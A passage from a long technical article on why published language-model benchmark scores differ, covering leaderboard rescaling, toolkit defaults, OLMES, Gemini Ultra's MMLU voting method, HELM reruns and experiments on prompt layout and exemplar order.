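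Team allocation would score −17, but the rule sets any score below chance to zero, which raises the average from 0.4 to 6.1. This matters a good deal for weak models. A model that guesses throughout will tend to finish above zero, because bad luck on one task can no longer cancel good luck on another.

Rescaling also stretches the differences between models. Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 on GPQA as a base model and 4.92 after instruction tuning, and Hugging Face wondered whether the tuning had damaged its expert knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so the raw scores were about 40% and 29%, a gap of 11 points instead of 15. Even that gap may not reflect lost knowledge. The leaderboard scored GPQA by likelihood as well, and a chat-tuned model may give an odd probability to a bare answer, a form it would not normally write.

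#### The case of 18.61 and 9.57

The harness reported raw scores, and Hugging Face rescaled them only for display, as a maintainer explained to chenxiaobooo in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*. Anyone who wanted to match the displayed scores had to rescale by exactly the same rules. The researcher in the forum thread, who wanted to compare a new way of compressing Llama models with published results, had written code to do this. The researcher got 18.61 on MMLU-Pro from Hugging Face's own file for Llama 2 7B, while the leaderboard showed 9.57.

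The researcher's code took zero as the lower limit for MMLU-Pro. With ten options the limit should be 0.1, which gives the published score:

$$\frac{0.1861 - 0.1}{1 - 0.1} = 0.0957$$

The IFEval scores also differed, at 18.48 in the file and 25.19 on the leaderboard. The file gave two IFEval scores: the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction (18.48%) and the share of individual instructions it followed (31.89%). Another user guessed that the leaderboard showed their average, which is 25.19. BBH and MuSR matched exactly. Small differences on MATH and GPQA remained unexplained, though they may have arisen because the researcher gave each subtask equal weight and Hugging Face did not.

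The correction for guessing on MMLU-Pro was only approximate. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options. Random guessing therefore scores about 11%, which the leaderboard would have displayed as 1 instead of 0. With 11% as the chance level, Llama 2 7B's score drops from 9.6 to about 8.6. ekurtic proposed correcting each question for its own number of options and offered to write the code. The maintainers welcomed the offer, but their code for this step was private, and they eventually closed the thread for inactivity. They also assumed five options for every MuSR object placement question, but recojt found between two and five in *Normalization for MuSR object placement*.

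None of these corrections would change many conclusions. But a reader who sees only a model's MMLU-Pro score of 9.57 could easily mistake it for a raw score below chance.

### What toolkits do by default

Most people who run a toolkit keep its default settings, so the maintainers' choices affect a large share of published scores. Biderman and colleagues let users of LM Evaluation Harness run any benchmark, but they recommend a way to run each one. They first look for a procedure that most language model developers use. If there isn't one, they fall back on the benchmark's official code, then on the procedure most evaluators use, and finally on their own preference among the common versions.

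Biderman and colleagues put developers first because developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and because many never release the models they tested, so others can compare results only by copying their methods. But developers have an interest in high scores. Biderman and colleagues call evaluations "advertisements" and describe pressure to choose flattering prompts. The choice of whose procedure to follow hardly matters for MMLU, because most developers kept to the one in the original paper. Of the well-known benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues reviewed, this was true only of MMLU and MATH.

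OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has two main scoring methods, which its *FAQ* calls "ppl" and "gen". These labels also appear in the names of its test configurations. In ppl, short for perplexity, the software adds each option to the prompt in turn and chooses the version with the highest average log-probability per token. Gen is ordinary generative scoring.

The choice between ppl and gen normally depends on the model. Base models get ppl on multiple-choice questions and gen on everything else, while chat models always get gen because many commercial services don't reveal probabilities. On MMLU and C-Eval, a base model and the chat model built from it will usually have scores from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning. Some BBH tasks list options and could use ppl, but word sorting has none, and any run with written reasoning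 has to use gen.

OpenCompass also has a version of the letter rule in the original MMLU code, which the harness adopted as its fix in 2023. The rule is faster than ppl because it needs one model run per question instead of one per option. But OpenCompass's developers rarely use it and consider it unreliable, because spaces around the letter can change the tokens. The same kind of problem may have affected LLaMA.

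In gen mode, scores depend heavily on how the software extracts the answer. The OpenCompass documentation lists taking the first capital letter in the reply as a common method for MMLU, C-Eval and BBH. This works if the model writes "A" or "(A)", but "The answer is A" gets no credit because its first capital is T. The limit on reply length also matters. Huawei Cloud's sample command for running MMLU in gen mode allows 16 tokens, enough for a letter or a short phrase but not for a chain of thought.

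*OpenCompass* describes a newer, more lenient method in which a fixed rule marks the replies and a language model then reviews only those marked wrong. This saves money and recovers correct answers in unexpected formats. The second stage can only raise a score, because the model doesn't review answers that the rule wrongly accepted. The software also reports the rule's accuracy separately, so a reader with both figures can see how much the second stage added.

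Even the number of exemplars can be hard to tell from the settings. OpenCompass's ZeroRetriever component fetches no exemplars from the dataset. A run that uses it is usually zero-shot, but the prompt template may itself contain exemplars.

### Pinned versions and saved answers

The simplest remedy is to test every model with the same version of the code, as Hugging Face did by "pinning" the harness. This kept the leaderboard's scores consistent with one another, but the harness kept changing, and people who ran newer versions got different results. For the second leaderboard, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote separate settings files for its tasks and planned automatic tests to keep the results stable through later updates.

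Pinning a version of the evaluation code also preserves its mistakes. The first leaderboard used the same faulty version for every model, yet this lowered LLaMA's scores far more than Falcon's. Pinning does let others repeat a measurement, which is how Hugging Face could trace the dispute to particular lines of code.

Saved answers help reveal errors that an average score would hide. The harness can store the model's output for every question, and Hugging Face published these files for the second leaderboard. Users such as nicobuko, in *Wrong results or am i understanding something wrong?*, went through individual answers.

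Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used such files in *Every Eval Ever* to compare official HELM results, question by question, with their own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the two runs had drawn different examples from the same dataset because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official replies from Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored slightly higher. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the disagreements to random sampling of the replies. Some smaller disagreements remained unexplained because the official records lacked details of how the models had been run.

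### OLMES: letters or full text, whichever scores higher

Fixing the code doesn't tell an evaluator which code to fix. OLMES is an attempt to settle the main choices and give reasons for them. Gu and colleagues begin with the scattered results for ARC-Challenge, the set of harder school science questions from the first section:

| Where the scores come from | Exemplars | Scoring | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
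|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | full text | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Meta's Llama 3 model card | 25 | letters | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| OLMES | 5 | letters (the higher of two) | 67.3% | 79.3% |

On the leaderboard the two models look equal, while Meta's figures put them 11 points apart. Both sources describe the test as 25-shot ARC-Challenge.

OLMES evaluates every model on each test twice, once by listing the options and scoring the answer letter, and once by showing only the question and scoring the full answer text. It reports the higher score.

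Gu and colleagues base this rule on how models develop. They tested OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MMLU repeatedly during its training. For about the first 400 billion tokens of training text, it scored at chance with answer letters but clearly above chance with full answer texts. After that it learned the letter format, and its letter score overtook its full-text score. Letters also separate strong models better. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with full texts.

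OLMES also gives each task five fixed exemplars with a balanced mix of correct letters. It uses a random 1,000 questions from any test with more than 1,500, except MMLU, on the grounds that prompt format causes more variation than the smaller sample does. It puts a space before every option letter so that the letter is the same token in the list and in the answer. For scoring full answer texts, OLMES specifies how to adjust for length on each dataset. Gu and colleagues tested four adjustments on 15 base models, and the prescribed one was on average within about a point of the best one for each model.

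The effect on measured knowledge can be large. Falcon-7B scored 25.4% on MMLU in Hugging Face's run of the original code, which is indistinguishable from guessing. It scores 42.1% under OLMES, which uses its full-text score. Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing almost none of the answers and about 23% of them. RedPajama-INCITE-7B's score rises similarly, from 26.9% to 40.1%. Some of the increase may come from wrong options that sound implausible even without the question, but the letter scores clearly understated how much knowledge these models had stored.

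Taking the higher of two noisy scores raises the result on average, even when a model is equally good at both formats. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, such a model would gain up to about 0.8 points. That is small next to the gaps above, though it could decide a close ranking. A column of OLMES scores also mixes two question formats, so readers need the marks Gu and colleagues put on the scores that come from letters.

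The Allen Institute for AI, where most of the OLMES team works, has used the standard for its own models, as in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). OLMES covers base models and multiple-choice questions. The 2024 version has no rules for chain-of-thought prompts, extracting answers from written replies, or chat models. Most evaluation of leading models now takes place in these areas.

### Shared records of results

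Hugging Face has since archived the Open LLM Leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models, according to the company's *OpenEvals*. Newer projects collect results from many sources and record how each evaluator produced them, instead of trying to run every model on one system.

Every Eval Ever, which launched in February 2026, is a common file format and a public database. Each record includes who ran the test, the model and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the metric means. It can also include the individual answers. Converters translate output from HELM, LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues use LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% as an example of why Every Eval Ever is needed. The database keeps both scores as valid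 records and includes the difference in toolkit.

The format can't supply details that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results didn't include the platform the model ran on. On average across the database's 31 source formats, only 23% of records gave the sampling temperature, and only 23% gave the limit on reply length. A record without these details may be little more useful than a number in a table.

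Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), from the same month, instead has a benchmark's publishers write a specification file, in a format based on Inspect AI, that explains how to run it. Anyone can then submit a score for any model, with a link to the source, and the scores appear on both the model's and the benchmark's pages. A badge marks results that others can reproduce. MMLU-Pro was among the first benchmarks included. Developers can hide results that others submit for their models, so the displayed scores may still favour them. The two systems can work together, and EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to link a full record to the score on a model's page.

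### Which rule is fair to which model

Agreeing on a single rule would have prevented the 2023 dispute, but someone would still have had to choose it. Hugging Face considered using the program with the highest average score, since it would bring out the most ability, and said this was the original code. In Hugging Face's own table, however, HELM is slightly ahead, averaging 42.6% across the eight models, compared with 42.3% for the original code and 40.2% for the old harness. The averages also depend on which models are included. Three of the eight scored highest in the old harness, and a list with more models like them would have favoured it.

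Biderman and colleagues found a similar split among newer models. They tested five base models on MMLU without exemplars, once in the usual letter style and once in a style they call "hybrid". Mistral-7B scored 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with the hybrid, while Falcon-7B scored 25.4% and 29.1%. They also suggest that if letters had been the standard format when GPT-NeoX-20B appeared, it would have scored close to chance, and its developers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, might have blamed their training data instead of the format.

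Developers can also tune their models to a fixed rule. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the leaderboard's format, down to the characters between parts of the prompt. Such a model would move up the ranking without learning any new facts.

The fair scoring method depends on what the score is for. To find out which facts a base model has stored, an evaluator has good reason to try several formats and keep the best result, as OLMES does, because the model may fail in one format even when it has stored the fact. Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know whether it will give the right answer when asked, and should count a reply with no usable answer as a failure. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so evaluators can score their models only on written answers, the format small base models handle worst.

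## Scores in model announcements: Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Many published scores come from developers who test their own models and choose the prompting method. On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra with an MMLU score of 90.0%. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) called it the first model to outperform human experts on the exam. Google compared the score with the 86.4% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had answered each question once, after five exemplars, while Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought per question and software had chosen among the answers. Without this procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with five exemplars.

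### A vote with a fallback

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), calls the method "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". The model writes $k$ chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the chains differ. Google used 32 chains for Gemini Ultra and 8 for the smaller Gemini Pro. Software then reads the final answer from each chain and counts the votes. If the most popular option has a large enough share, it becomes the model's answer. If not, the software ignores the chains and takes the answer the model gives by greedy decoding, without written reasoning. In symbols, with $v_c$ as option $c$'s share of the votes and $\tau$ as the threshold:

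$$\hat{c} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c v_c & \text{if } \max_c v_c \ge \tau \\ c_{\text{greedy}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 20 of 32 chains on the tide question end in A, 8 in B and 4 in C. A has 62.5% of the votes, so it is the final answer if the threshold is 60%, but with a threshold of 70% the greedy answer is used instead. Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

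Without the fallback, this is plain majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency. It yields one answer per question and, unlike pass@k, needs no answer key. Voting mainly removes occasional slips. If 60% of the chains reach one option and the rest scatter over the other three, the vote will almost always select that option, whether or not it is correct.

### Four regimes, two orders

The technical report has scores for both models under four regimes:

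| Regime | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | −2.7 |
| Greedy, no chain-of-thought | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | −2.3 |
| Vote over 32 chains, with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

Gemini Ultra is ahead of GPT-4 only in the last row, where it falls back on the greedy answer if too few chains agree. This method scores 6 points higher than the greedy run and 5 points higher than the plain vote. When enough chains agree, it gives the same answers as the plain vote, so its lead over the greedy run comes entirely from those questions. On the other questions it gives the same answers as the greedy run, so its lead over the plain vote comes entirely from them.

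Written reasoning therefore added 6 points to Gemini Ultra's overall score on questions where its chains agreed and subtracted 5 on questions where they didn't. If the chains disagreed on a quarter of the questions, the greedy answers to those questions would have been right 20 percentage points more often than the vote. The model may have recognised the right option immediately and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. The same pattern would appear if some chains had no readable answer, or if the model had memorised questions from its training data.

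GPT-4 gained about 3 points from voting and nothing more from the fallback. Since Google tuned the threshold for each model, the best threshold for GPT-4 may have been so low that the vote nearly always determined the answer.

The technical report's main table includes GPT-4's score with 32 chains, so readers can compare the two models under the same procedure. Some other rows also compare scores obtained by different methods. On GSM8K, Gemini Ultra's 94.4% comes from a vote over 32 samples, while GPT-4's 92.0% comes from fine-tuning and a five-example prompt. On BBH, all the listed scores are three-shot, and Gemini Ultra leads by 83.6% to 83.1%, a difference well within sampling error.

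The claim that Gemini Ultra outperforms human experts also depends on the regime. Its score of 90.04% is 0.24 points above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. That difference is about one standard error of the score, and the uncertainty in the expert estimate is much larger. In the other three regimes, Gemini Ultra scores at least 4.8 points below the expert estimate.

### Each model's best regime, or one regime for all

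There is a reasonable case for reporting a model's results with the prompting method that gives its best score. MMLU tests reading and reasoning as well as knowledge, and the human experts in the comparison had time to work through their exams. A common prompt may also suit one model better than another, as the letter format did in 2023. For someone who wants to know what a model can do with reasonable resources, its best result is more useful than its result on a common prompt.

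Comparing models' best results is fair only if the search for the best prompting method was equally thorough for each model. Google devised the voting method while testing its own model, so GPT-4's score with that method may not be the best GPT-4 can achieve. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the model must write about 450,000 chains of thought for the whole test. Users had no simple way to apply it to their own questions, and the blogger thezvi wondered when Google would build it into the product.

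Testing both models under the same regime makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it doesn't settle which is better, because GPT-4 scores higher with a plain vote and Gemini Ultra scores higher with the fallback. The announcement compared one model's score under its best regime with the other's under its ordinary one, so it neither used a common regime nor showed both models at their best. Reporting both models under both regimes, as the technical report does, gives readers more information than either kind of comparison alone.

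### Gemini Pro between 62% and 79%

Outsiders could not test Gemini Ultra in December 2023, but they could test Gemini Pro. Google reported MMLU scores for Pro of 71.8% with five-shot prompting and 79.1% with eight chains of thought and the fallback. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* reports 65.2% with five-shot prompting and 62.1% with a single chain of thought. The four scores span 17 points.

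In Google's table, Gemini Pro is ahead of GPT-3.5 five-shot, by 71.8% to 70%, but in the independent test it is behind, by 65.2% to 67.8%. The testers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI, gave all models the same prompts and used greedy decoding, deciding against sampling and voting because of the cost. In the five-shot runs, they took the first character of the reply as the answer and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. In the chain-of-thought runs, the software entered C whenever it found no answer.

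The testers attributed the gap to the models' sensitivity to prompts. Gemini Pro also chose D far too often, which may mean that Google had not tuned it much on multiple-choice questions. Google's safety filters would have lowered the score further, but the testers had switched them off. With the filters on, Gemini Pro answered only 28% of the questions on human sexuality and 85% of those on moral scenarios.

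### HELM's rerun of 25 models

Such disagreements led Stanford's HELM team to run all of MMLU itself. In May 2024, Mai and Liang listed several problems with developers' scores in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They noted that the Gemini Ultra comparison wasn't controlled and that outsiders got a lower score for Gemini Pro than its developer had reported. Many developers had also published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them, and most had not reported using an open-source toolkit. Some had tested internal versions of their models that the public couldn't use.

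Mai and Liang tested models on every question in all 57 of MMLU's subjects and gave each model the same five examples per subject. The models had to write the answer letter as text, because services such as Anthropic's no longer provided token probabilities. Mai and Liang published every prompt and reply.

Even so, Mai and Liang could not give every model the same prompt. Anthropic's service required prompts for Claude 2 to be written as a dialogue. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but replied in full sentences, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter, to keep the format of its answers from affecting its score.

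These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's figure | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4% | 68.8% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 73.4% | 74.4% | +1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

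The eight models available only through their developers' services all scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points. The 17 downloadable models scored an average of 0.5 points higher than reported, with 13 of them above their developers' figures. Claude Instant and Qwen1.5 32B had the same developer-reported score but were 5.6 points apart in HELM.

Developers of closed models may have chosen more flattering settings, knowing that outsiders couldn't repeat the test exactly. There are also more innocent explanations. Most of the closed models were chat models, which are less likely to answer with just a letter. The prompting methods may also have differed. Google's technical report lists the same 78.5% for Claude 2 as a five-shot chain-of-thought score, so Anthropic's figure for Claude 2.1 may also come from a test that allowed written reasoning.

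GPT-4 has three MMLU scores without chain-of-thought: 86.4% from OpenAI, 84.2% from Google and 82.4% from HELM. Gemini Ultra's five-shot score of 83.7% is between Google's and HELM's scores for GPT-4. HELM also has a second MMLU score for many models on its smaller leaderboard, HELM Lite, which used only five of the 57 subjects.

### Base-model tables in 2025 and 2026

Developers' reports now usually state how the model was prompted for each score, at least for base models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares Alibaba's models with competitors' models, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compare only DeepSeek's models with one another.

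| | *Qwen3 Technical Report* | *DeepSeek-V4* | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | five-shot | five-shot | not in the table |
| C-Eval | not in the table | five-shot | five-shot |
| BBH | three-shot, chain-of-thought | three-shot | three-shot |
| Scoring rule for these exams | not given | exact match | exact match |
| Toolkit | a common pipeline, not named | internal | internal |
| Competitors' scores | Alibaba's own runs | none | none |

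Alibaba ran all the base models in its comparison through one pipeline, which avoids the problem with the Gemini comparison. On MMLU, its largest base model scored 87.8% and DeepSeek-V3 Base scored 87.2%. This 0.6-point gap exceeds the sampling error only if the two models' results are fairly strongly correlated. Outsiders can't easily check whether the pipeline suits Alibaba's models better than the others.

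DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best base model in DeepSeek's V4 report, scored 90.1% on MMLU with five exemplars, about the same as Gemini Ultra's headline score. The tables label the scoring rule "EM", for exact match, but don't show how the answer was found in the model's output or whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning can change a BBH score by 15 points or more. The three models probably did so, since they scored 87% to 88% on BBH.

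The C-Eval scores are also reported without a split. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scores 93.1%, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scores 92.1%. A one-point gap would be clear evidence of a difference on the test split but could easily be chance on the much smaller validation split. DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points as equal, but this margin is narrower than the sampling error on BBH, where the standard error of a single score near 87% is already about 0.4 points.

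DeepSeek changed some prompting regimes between the two reports, and even a small change like this can mislead someone who combines their tables. AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, went from zero-shot to between three and five exemplars. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base rose from 82.6% to 83.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base from 83.1% to 84.4%, though neither model had changed. The new DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base scored 83.4%, which is higher than both predecessors' zero-shot scores but lower than their scores under the new regime. DeepSeek labelled the change and reran the older models, so a careful reader can avoid comparing scores from different regimes.

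Other developers disclose more. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a report on the Ouro models, lists the settings for each benchmark. MMLU was run with five exemplars and log-probabilities, and BBH with three exemplars, chain-of-thought and strict matching of the answer. Both were run in LM Evaluation Harness. To repeat these tests, an outsider would have to guess the toolkit's version but little else.

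Developers can also be transparent about an in-house toolkit. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a private toolkit that presents MMLU's five exemplars as earlier turns in a chat. The toolkit takes the most probable next token as the answer or, if that token isn't a letter from A to D, the most probable of the four letters. In practice this is close to the original MMLU rule. HELM's text-based rule would give no credit when the fallback is needed, so scores from the two methods wouldn't be comparable even though both are five-shot.

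Using one toolkit and identical prompts for every model still leaves the choice of regime open. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, includes three MMLU scores for each competitor. The third column here uses a "cloze" format, which generally means scoring the answer texts without listing the options:

| Base model | Default | Five-shot | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6% | 76.7% | 48.0% |
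| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.4% | 71.9% | 49.2% |

The newer Qwen3.5 9B scores 2.8 points higher than Alibaba's older model by default and 1.2 higher in the cloze format, but 4.8 lower with five examples. A report that gave only the usual five-shot scores would have made the newer model look worse at factual recall.

### Thinking budgets and fixed settings

Reasoning models add another setting, the amount of thinking allowed. Qwen3 users can switch thinking off or set a thinking budget, which limits the number of thinking tokens. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes steady improvement as the budget grows. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max, which DeepSeek trained with different length penalties and context windows. Think Max also adds an instruction to the prompt to reason as thoroughly as possible, so its scores reflect a different prompt as well as more thinking.

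This makes the Gemini dispute less unusual than it looked in 2023. A long thinking budget and a vote over 32 chains both use extra computation on each question to improve accuracy. But users can select the thinking mode, unlike the vote, so a score labelled with that mode measures a setup they can use.

Developers may also score thinking models differently from base models. For its thinking models, the Ouro team switched from the public harness to an in-house one, sampled replies at a temperature of 1.0 and used another language model to judge the answers. The team's thinking-model and base-model scores therefore differ in how they were measured, as well as in whether the model used thinking.

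Independent testers now tend to fix the prompt and list each thinking mode separately, so readers can tell which mode produced a score. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test built from knowledge statements, lists Qwen3-30B-A3B at 40.6% in a version trained for thinking and 25.6% in non-thinking mode. Alibaba released the thinking version later, so further training may account for part of the 15-point gap.

*WorldBench* (2026), a test with images, gave 15 models the same prompt, which encouraged a brief explanation before the answer, and extracted the answers with fixed pattern rules. It used each developer's defaults for temperature and similar settings. This setup is a compromise between testing all models under the same conditions and testing each under its own. The defaults reflect how most people use a model, but if a developer changes them, the score may change even though the prompt and the model's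 parameters have not.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, suggest recording the date of each run, because companies sometimes point an existing model name to a new version without notice. They also ask for the cost and the rule for combining repeated attempts, such as a majority vote. They graded twelve papers that introduced benchmarks, scoring five kinds of disclosure from 0 for none to 1 for full. The four papers on conventional benchmarks, including MMLU, averaged 0.66, and the eight on benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38.

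Only two of the twelve fully disclosed how they had run the models. One person did all the grading in a single pass, and the sample contains no model announcements, so the averages are only a rough guide to developers' habits. The finding most relevant to the Gemini case is that none of the eight agent papers gave the cost of its runs. Knowing the cost would help a reader tell a single attempt from the best of a thousand.

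## Changing only the layout: experiments on prompt format

A developer can disclose the number of exemplars, the scoring rule and the toolkit without mentioning whether a colon follows the word "Answer" or whether the options have letters or numbers. In the 2023 leaderboard dispute, the three toolkits' templates differed in such details, but so did their scoring rules, so those scores don't isolate the effect of layout. Between 2021 and 2024, other researchers kept the questions and the model fixed, changed only the form of the prompt, and measured swings of tens of points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation came from rigid scoring and that the models themselves are fairly stable.

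### Colons, capitals and line breaks

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread, which generates equivalent layouts of a prompt and searches for the ones with the highest and lowest scores. It treats a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a label such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The tool can change the separators, the spaces or line breaks between fields, the capitalisation of the labels, and the numbering of a list. It leaves the labels' wording alone. Two equivalent layouts of the tide question might be:

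```
Question: Why are ocean tides largest at new moon and full moon?
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Why are ocean tides largest at new moon and full moon? || ANSWER -
```

The result for a task is its spread, the gap between the best and worst layouts $p_i$:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{Acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{Acc}(p_i)$$

Running every layout on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each layout's accuracy. It draws a random value from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that layout's distribution. Promising layouts therefore get most of the questions. Half the budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst. With 320 layouts and 51,200 answers in total, the estimated spread was within one point of the true value.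 Dividing the same budget equally among the layouts gave an error of four points.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks (19 multiple-choice and 34 classification) and kept the exemplars and their order fixed. They tested Llama 2 in three sizes, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. With only ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 layouts, the median was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B with one exemplar and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. Larger models, more exemplars and instruction tuning didn't remove the effect.

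Some very small changes had large effects, as in these examples that Sclar and colleagues picked out:

| Task | Change to the layout | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | spaces instead of colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| 317 | a space added after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| 322 | "comment" and "answer" in small letters instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

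Task 280 asks the model to sort passages into four types of stereotype, so blind guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.3% suggests that the model kept choosing a label that was rarely correct. The colons apparently biased it towards that label, so the score is little evidence of whether it could tell the types apart.

Most changes had a much smaller effect. Sclar and colleagues found that 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least five points when they ranked the valid answers by probability, and 24% did when they required the model's reply to begin with the expected answer. The increase under the stricter rule is early evidence for the view that Hua and colleagues later defended.

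Layout also affected comparisons between models. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same layout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

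Sclar and colleagues also could not find a good layout by improving a poor one step by step. They made two single changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order.

The spread between the best and worst layouts can only grow as the search includes more layouts. Going from 10 layouts to 20 widened it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of layouts. Most of the tasks were classification problems with unusual labels, which may be more sensitive to layout than ordinary exam questions.

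### The order of the exemplars

Sclar and colleagues fixed the order of the exemplars because earlier experiments had shown that it could matter as much as the template. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four film reviews labelled positive or negative in all 24 possible orders and had GPT-2 and GPT-3 models classify new reviews. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance level.

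A good order for one model could be useless for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little across orders on film reviews (standard deviation 0.6 points), but it varied much more on separating subjective from objective sentences (7.3 points).

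Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced these swings to three biases in GPT-3. The model tended to output answers that were common among the exemplars, answers that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. With one negative and one positive exemplar, the smaller GPT-3 model scored 88.5% when the positive one came last and 51.3% when it came first.

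The same biases affected factual recall. Zhao and colleagues used LAMA, a set of unfinished sentences such as "Obama was born in" that the model has to complete with a fact. With four exemplars, 50.2% of the smaller model's answers repeated an answer from one of the exemplars, although repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last exemplar's answer about twice as much as the first one's. The model may therefore have stored some of the facts it got wrong, but given a recent answer from the prompt instead.

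#### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data. They keep the exemplars and the layout but replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows must come from the prompt or from its training. In general form, the correction turns the vector of answer probabilities $\hat{p}$ into new scores:

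$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b)$$

For classification, $b$ is zero and $W$ is a diagonal matrix that contains one divided by each probability for the content-free input. The softmax function only rescales the scores to add up to one, so the chosen answer is simply

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x_{\text{N/A}})}$$

In one of their examples, GPT-3 rated the "review" N/A as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose it rates a lukewarm review as 58% positive and 42% negative. Without calibration, the answer is "positive". Dividing each probability by the corresponding one for N/A gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the calibrated answer is "negative". Calibration has raised the threshold for a positive rating from 50% to 61.8%. Brown and colleagues' adjustment with a bare "Answer:" works on the same principle.

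Calibration greatly improved results on some tasks. With four exemplars, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of exemplars fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On LAMA, calibration helped mainly without exemplars, where it raised the same model's score from 23.5% to 30.1%. With eight exemplars, the model scored 63.8% uncalibrated and 63.6% calibrated. Exemplars alone thus raised accuracy by 40 points, compared with 6.6 for calibration alone. Dividing out a preference for common words probably doesn't help the model determine whether a sentence should end in a city, a country or a date.

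These models are old, but the problem persists. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the choice of exemplars with their order, and finds that order is still important and that universally good orders are hard to identify. MMLU's fixed exemplars make scores easier to reproduce, but each model's score still depends on how well that prompt suits it.

### Preferred letters

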